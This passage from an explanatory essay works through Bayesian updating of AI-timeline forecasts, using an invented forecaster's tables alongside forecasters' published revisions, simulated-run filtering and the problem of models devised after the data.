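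P(M|E,H) = P(M|H) × P(E|M) / P(E|H)

For the feedback model under the short hypothesis, the new weight is 0.577 × 0.50 / 0.346, or 0.83. The table gives all the weights before and after one above-trend release. All the invented forecaster's figures, including these, are illustrative.

| Model | Short, before | Short, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.577 | 0.832 | 0.025 | 0.104 |
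| Steady trend | 0.315 | 0.137 | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Compute-limited | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.377 | 0.312 |
| Missing ingredient | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.377 | 0.312 |

The steady trend assigned the release a probability of 0.15 under both hypotheses, but it lost weight under the short one and gained weight under the long one. A model gains weight when the probability it assigned to the release is above the average for its hypothesis, which was 0.346 for the short hypothesis and 0.121 for the long one.

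### Several releases in a row

Suppose the next two years also bring above-trend releases, and every model keeps giving such releases the same probability.

| Release | Probability, short | Probability, long | Ratio for this release | Ratio for all so far | Powers of the first ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.346 | 0.121 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Second | 0.440 | 0.155 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
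| Third | 0.481 | 0.247 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 23.4 |

The last column reuses the first ratio, about 2.86, for each release. Its final figure, 23.4, can't be right because evidence about the models can favour the short hypothesis by a factor of at most 22.9.

Plain multiplication works for simple hypotheses, where the first release doesn't change the probability of the second. In a composite hypothesis, the first release is evidence about which model is true, so it changes the probability of the next one. After two above-trend releases, the feedback model has 95% of the weight under the short hypothesis, and the probability of a third is 0.48. That can hardly rise further, because the feedback model gives only 0.50. Under the long hypothesis, the feedback model's weight has grown from 2.5% to 33%, which has doubled the probability of an above-trend release. After a third, its weight is 68%, and a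 fourth would favor the short hypothesis by a ratio of only 1.3.

The forecaster can check the total ratio without updating the weights after each release. Feedback gives three above-trend releases in a row a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125. The steady trend gives them about 0.003, and the other two models give them 0.001 each. Averaging with the original weights gives 0.073 for the short hypothesis and 0.0046 for the long one, a ratio of 15.8 again. This also shows that the order of the releases doesn't matter. One above-trend release and one below-trend release give a total ratio of 1.1 in either order.

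Both methods assume that, once we know the model, knowing the result of one release doesn't help us predict the next. Measurement error can break this assumption. If METR overestimates the time horizon of this year's best AI, this year's growth looks too large. The same error then makes next year's growth look too small, because that growth is measured from an inflated starting point.

### Greenblatt's revision of August 2025

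When real forecasters revise their dates, they usually mix the effect of new evidence with other changes of mind. Ryan Greenblatt explained his revisions in enough detail to show the difference. His milestone was the full automation of AI research and development. He changed his probabilities in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5:

| Arrival | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
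| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

The odds of "before 2029" against "2033 or later" fell from 0.5 to 0.27. If evidence alone caused this drop, its likelihood ratio would be 0.27 / 0.5, or about 0.55.

The change came partly from evidence about the pace of progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt says he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, and one unusually good model, OpenAI's o3, could account for the difference. Greenblatt now gave about a 25% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would take a doubling every 96 days. In January he had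 thought that outcome much more likely.

His other reasons concern the steps between that point and the milestone. He thought it would probably take more than a year to get from month-long tasks to automating all research engineering, and perhaps another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of the research. No result from 2025 established these durations, and he could have reached the same view in January by thinking longer. He doesn't say how much his estimates of them had changed, so we can't divide the 0.55 exactly.

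Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much the division could matter. Suppose that in August he gave a 40% chance that the remaining steps would take less than a year, and a 5% chance to other routes. Then 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.05 gives his 15%. If he had started the year with 50% for the month-long tasks and the same 40% for the steps, he would have been at 25%, and the whole fall would be due to evidence. But he would also have been at about 25% if he had started with 35% for the tasks and 57% for the steps. Then the evidence alone would have taken him only to 19%, and the other four points would come from a changed view of the steps.

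In the running example, if the forecaster changes their view of the steps, the table of arrival dates changes, and so do the prior odds and weights it sets. The new view shouldn't affect the likelihoods, because the forecaster would then be wrongly treating it as evidence from the releases.

Greenblatt also changed his weights. He wrote that most of the ways he could still see full automation arriving before 2028 involved a large breakthrough rather than steady fast progress with known methods. Another year of steady progress should therefore count less against early dates than 2025 did, as long as a breakthrough could still come later.

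Progress on or above the trend also made him more confident that the trend would last. This was a small reason to raise the chance of automation by 2033, but he judged that other considerations outweighed it. The forecaster's on-trend release similarly moves probability toward the middle hypothesis.

One reader objected that OpenAI may have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, a modest GPT-5 was almost as probable in worlds where AGI comes early as in worlds where it comes late, and the ratio should be closer to one.

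### The revisions of early 2026

Greenblatt reversed the August 2025 cut in early 2026, mostly in February. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 a bit below 30%, perhaps 26%, up from about 15%. This roughly doubles the odds of full automation by then rather than later. Greenblatt gives 30% to a looser milestone, at which a company would rather fire all its AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

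He says that when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded his expectations, he didn't update much, since some releases will be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations too. Changing weights can explain why later surprises count for more. In the earlier example, the leading model gives a surprising release a probability of 0.10 and a minority model gives it 0.40, and the minority model has 20% of the weight under the short hypothesis and 1% under the long one. The first surprise favors the short hypothesis by a ratio of only 1.6, because the leading model accounts for it fairly well. The ratio rises to 2.2 for the second surprise and 2.4 for the third, because the leading model has much more trouble explaining a run of surprises. The combined ratio is 8.3, whereas using the first ratio three times would give 3.7. Plain multiplication can therefore understate the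 evidence as well as overstate it.

Greenblatt also warns against double counting. More useful AI speeds up AI research, but his timelines already assumed that progress would accelerate as automation got closer. Similarly, someone who raises the weight on the feedback model after a release has already counted the faster progress that the model predicts. He lists evidence against his revision, mainly that AI has poor judgment in many fields and that its judgment is improving more slowly than its other abilities.

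*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also reported earlier dates that spring. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had continued the fast trend of 2024, but METR had also changed its set of tasks, and the forecasters had reanalysed old data. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut is about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his doubling time of four months. So perhaps a third of the change came from lowering the requirement rather than from the pace of AI progress.

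Opus 4.6 was both a point on this forecast's trend line and a reason to lower the requirement. Using it for both is legitimate only if something other than its time horizon impressed Kokotajlo.

### Keeping the simulated runs that match

The invented forecaster can reweight four models by hand. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues reweighted the AI Futures Project's simulated futures by keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times that month, the figure they had derived from METR's report on Anthropic. They left the model and the ranges of its settings unchanged.

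Bayes' rule can also be worked out by counting. If the invented forecaster simulated 10,000 futures, about 1,975 would contain an above-trend release, and the milestone would arrive by 2030 in about 961 of those. Dividing 961 by 1,975 gives 49%, the same result as the formula gives.

In the runs that Lifland and colleagues kept, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months away. A simpler extrapolation of recent gains in research taste gave July or September 2027. The forecast from the kept runs was earlier partly because it allowed for further automation. AI also tended to have better research taste in September 2026 in those runs, and in the median case its taste equalled that of a median human researcher.

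That level of taste is inferred from the model and the reported speed-up, so it is worth checking against other evidence. In the spring, Greenblatt found that poor judgment was the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small research projects. If taste was still poor in September, something else caused the speed-up, and February 2027 is probably too early.

The forecasters then required the runs to match a second estimate too, a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. This made the forecast slower, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May and had grown faster. If a typical run had been at 1.1 in May (an invented figure), its gain from AI would have risen sevenfold in six months, from 0.1 to 0.7. In a run that went from 1.2 to 1.7, the gain rose only 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7, so that run reaches the milestone later.

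A third condition might slow the forecast again. Naam reports that from June to October, the length of tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Filtering is least reliable when few runs match, and even Kokotajlo's settings had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 a probability below 4%. The surviving runs come from unusual combinations of settings, so the new forecast depends on extremes that the forecasters had little reason to examine closely. Being surprised by the speed-up was also awkward for the AI Futures Project, which had lengthened its timelines in December 2025 partly because it expected weaker speed-ups before full automation. In its next-to-last update, in August 2026, the group had described itself as "somewhat more confident".

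A filter can choose only among futures that the model can produce. If the model lacks an important cause of progress, the surviving runs reach the right speed-up for the wrong reason. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the model has such a flaw, and the surprising result has a probability of 30% if it does and 4% if it doesn't. After the result, the chance of a flaw rises to about 45%. The 30% is a guess, because "some flaw" is too vague to imply a definite probability.

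Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw by trying different settings and changing the structure of the model, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They didn't adopt February 2027 as their own forecast. They considered the filtered runs together with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

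Lifland's median fell from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi suspects that many people who revised their dates that month were making up for updates they should have made months earlier. If they were responding partly to older evidence, comparing their beliefs before and after the report would overstate what the report showed.

### Models invented after the release

Changing a model's settings after a release only shifts weight among futures the model already allowed. Adding a new cause of progress creates a new model. Because people write it already knowing about the release, it fits the release by construction and needs a low prior.

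The trick decks of 52 identical cards pose the same problem, since one of them fits whatever card comes up. In his 1997 book, quoted in Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Richard Royall turns over the ace of diamonds and accepts that it favours a deck of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal deck by 52 to 1. He considers the card strong evidence for the trick deck, and thinks that someone who still believes the deck is normal does so because they gave the trick deck a low prior.

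The prior for a trick deck has to be the probability it should have had before anybody saw the card. Suppose the chance of some trick deck is 1 in 1,000. There are 52 equally probable kinds, so "52 aces of diamonds" gets 1 in 52,000. Drawing the ace of diamonds multiplies its odds against a normal deck by 52, which cancels the division by 52 and brings them back to about 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who invents the deck after seeing the card and gives it the full 1 in 1,000 leaves out that division.

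The same applies to progress models. Suppose that after an above-trend release, someone proposes that a new kind of training data made this year special, and that the release therefore had a probability of 0.95. They could have proposed an equally specific explanation for a release on or below trend. If the three explanations together deserve a prior of 0.03, this one gets 0.01, and the release raises it to about 5%. With a prior of 0.20, the same as feedback had, it would rise to 55%. Splitting the prior among three bands reduces it by a factor of three. The reduction should be larger for a model that claims to explain more detail, such as the exact growth and which company achieved it.

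Deborah Mayo, the philosopher who wrote the Error Statistics essay, thinks that assigning a low prior to a hypothesis built to fit the data doesn't address the problem. She compares building such a hypothesis to firing shots at a barn and then painting the target around the holes. The hypothesis may be quite plausible, and its prior would be the same whether someone proposed it before or after seeing the data. In her view, the problem is that the test had little chance of showing that the hypothesis was wrong. Relying on priors also leaves the correction to the person most attached to the theory.

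Her last point matters for timelines because someone who sets a prior after a release can't easily forget the release. The card calculation is sound, but it requires an honest count of the other stories the same person might have told. A safer rule is to let a new model gain weight only from observations its author didn't use to build it. The new training-data model gains no weight from this year's release, but it can gain weight from the next one, or from older results its author hadn't consulted.

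Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a version of this rule to compare trend lines. It fits several curves to part of the historical data and scores each by how well it predicts the rest, which removes the advantage of a curve with many adjustable parameters. On three of four measures, the results are strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023. The people who chose the curves had probably seen the whole history, though, so a release that hasn't happened yet is a better test.

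### A year without the milestone

Time also changes the odds, even when no company releases anything. "By 2030" has a deadline, and each year that ends without the milestone removes some of the futures that would have made it true. Suppose the invented forecaster starts at the end of 2026 and spreads the short hypothesis evenly over the next four years. Leaving aside all releases, its probability falls as follows:

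| Milestone not reached by the end of | Ratio for that year, short against long | Probability of the short hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | 28% |
| 2027 | 0.75 | 22% |
| 2028 | 0.67 | 16% |
| 2029 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 2030 | 0 | 0% |

The long hypothesis gives a year without the milestone a probability of 1, so the ratio for such a year equals the probability that the short hypothesis gives it. If the release probabilities don't depend on the exact year of arrival, the forecaster can multiply this ratio by the ratio for the release. For example, if 2027 brings an on-trend release, which has a ratio of 0.93, and ends without the milestone, the combined ratio for the year is 0.70.

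Three above-trend releases, one each year, would take until the end of 2029. The forecaster then has to multiply the releases' ratio of 15.8 by 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.50, or 0.25, which leaves 3.9. The releases make feedback much more probable, but by then it has only one year left to produce the milestone.

Spreading the probability evenly across the years is a simplification, because the effect of a year without the milestone depends on the model. Under the steady trend, the horizon has to grow to some required length first, so arrival by 2030 mostly means arrival in 2029 or 2030, and a quiet 2027 barely lowers that probability. Under the missing-ingredient model, someone could find the idea in any year, so each year without it removes a similar share of the probability. Quiet years therefore also shift weight toward the models in which the milestone probably arrives late in the period.

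With the even spread, someone who gives the short hypothesis 28% at the end of 2026 and still gives it 28% at the end of 2029 must have seen evidence in between that multiplied the odds of "by 2030" against "not by 2030" by four.
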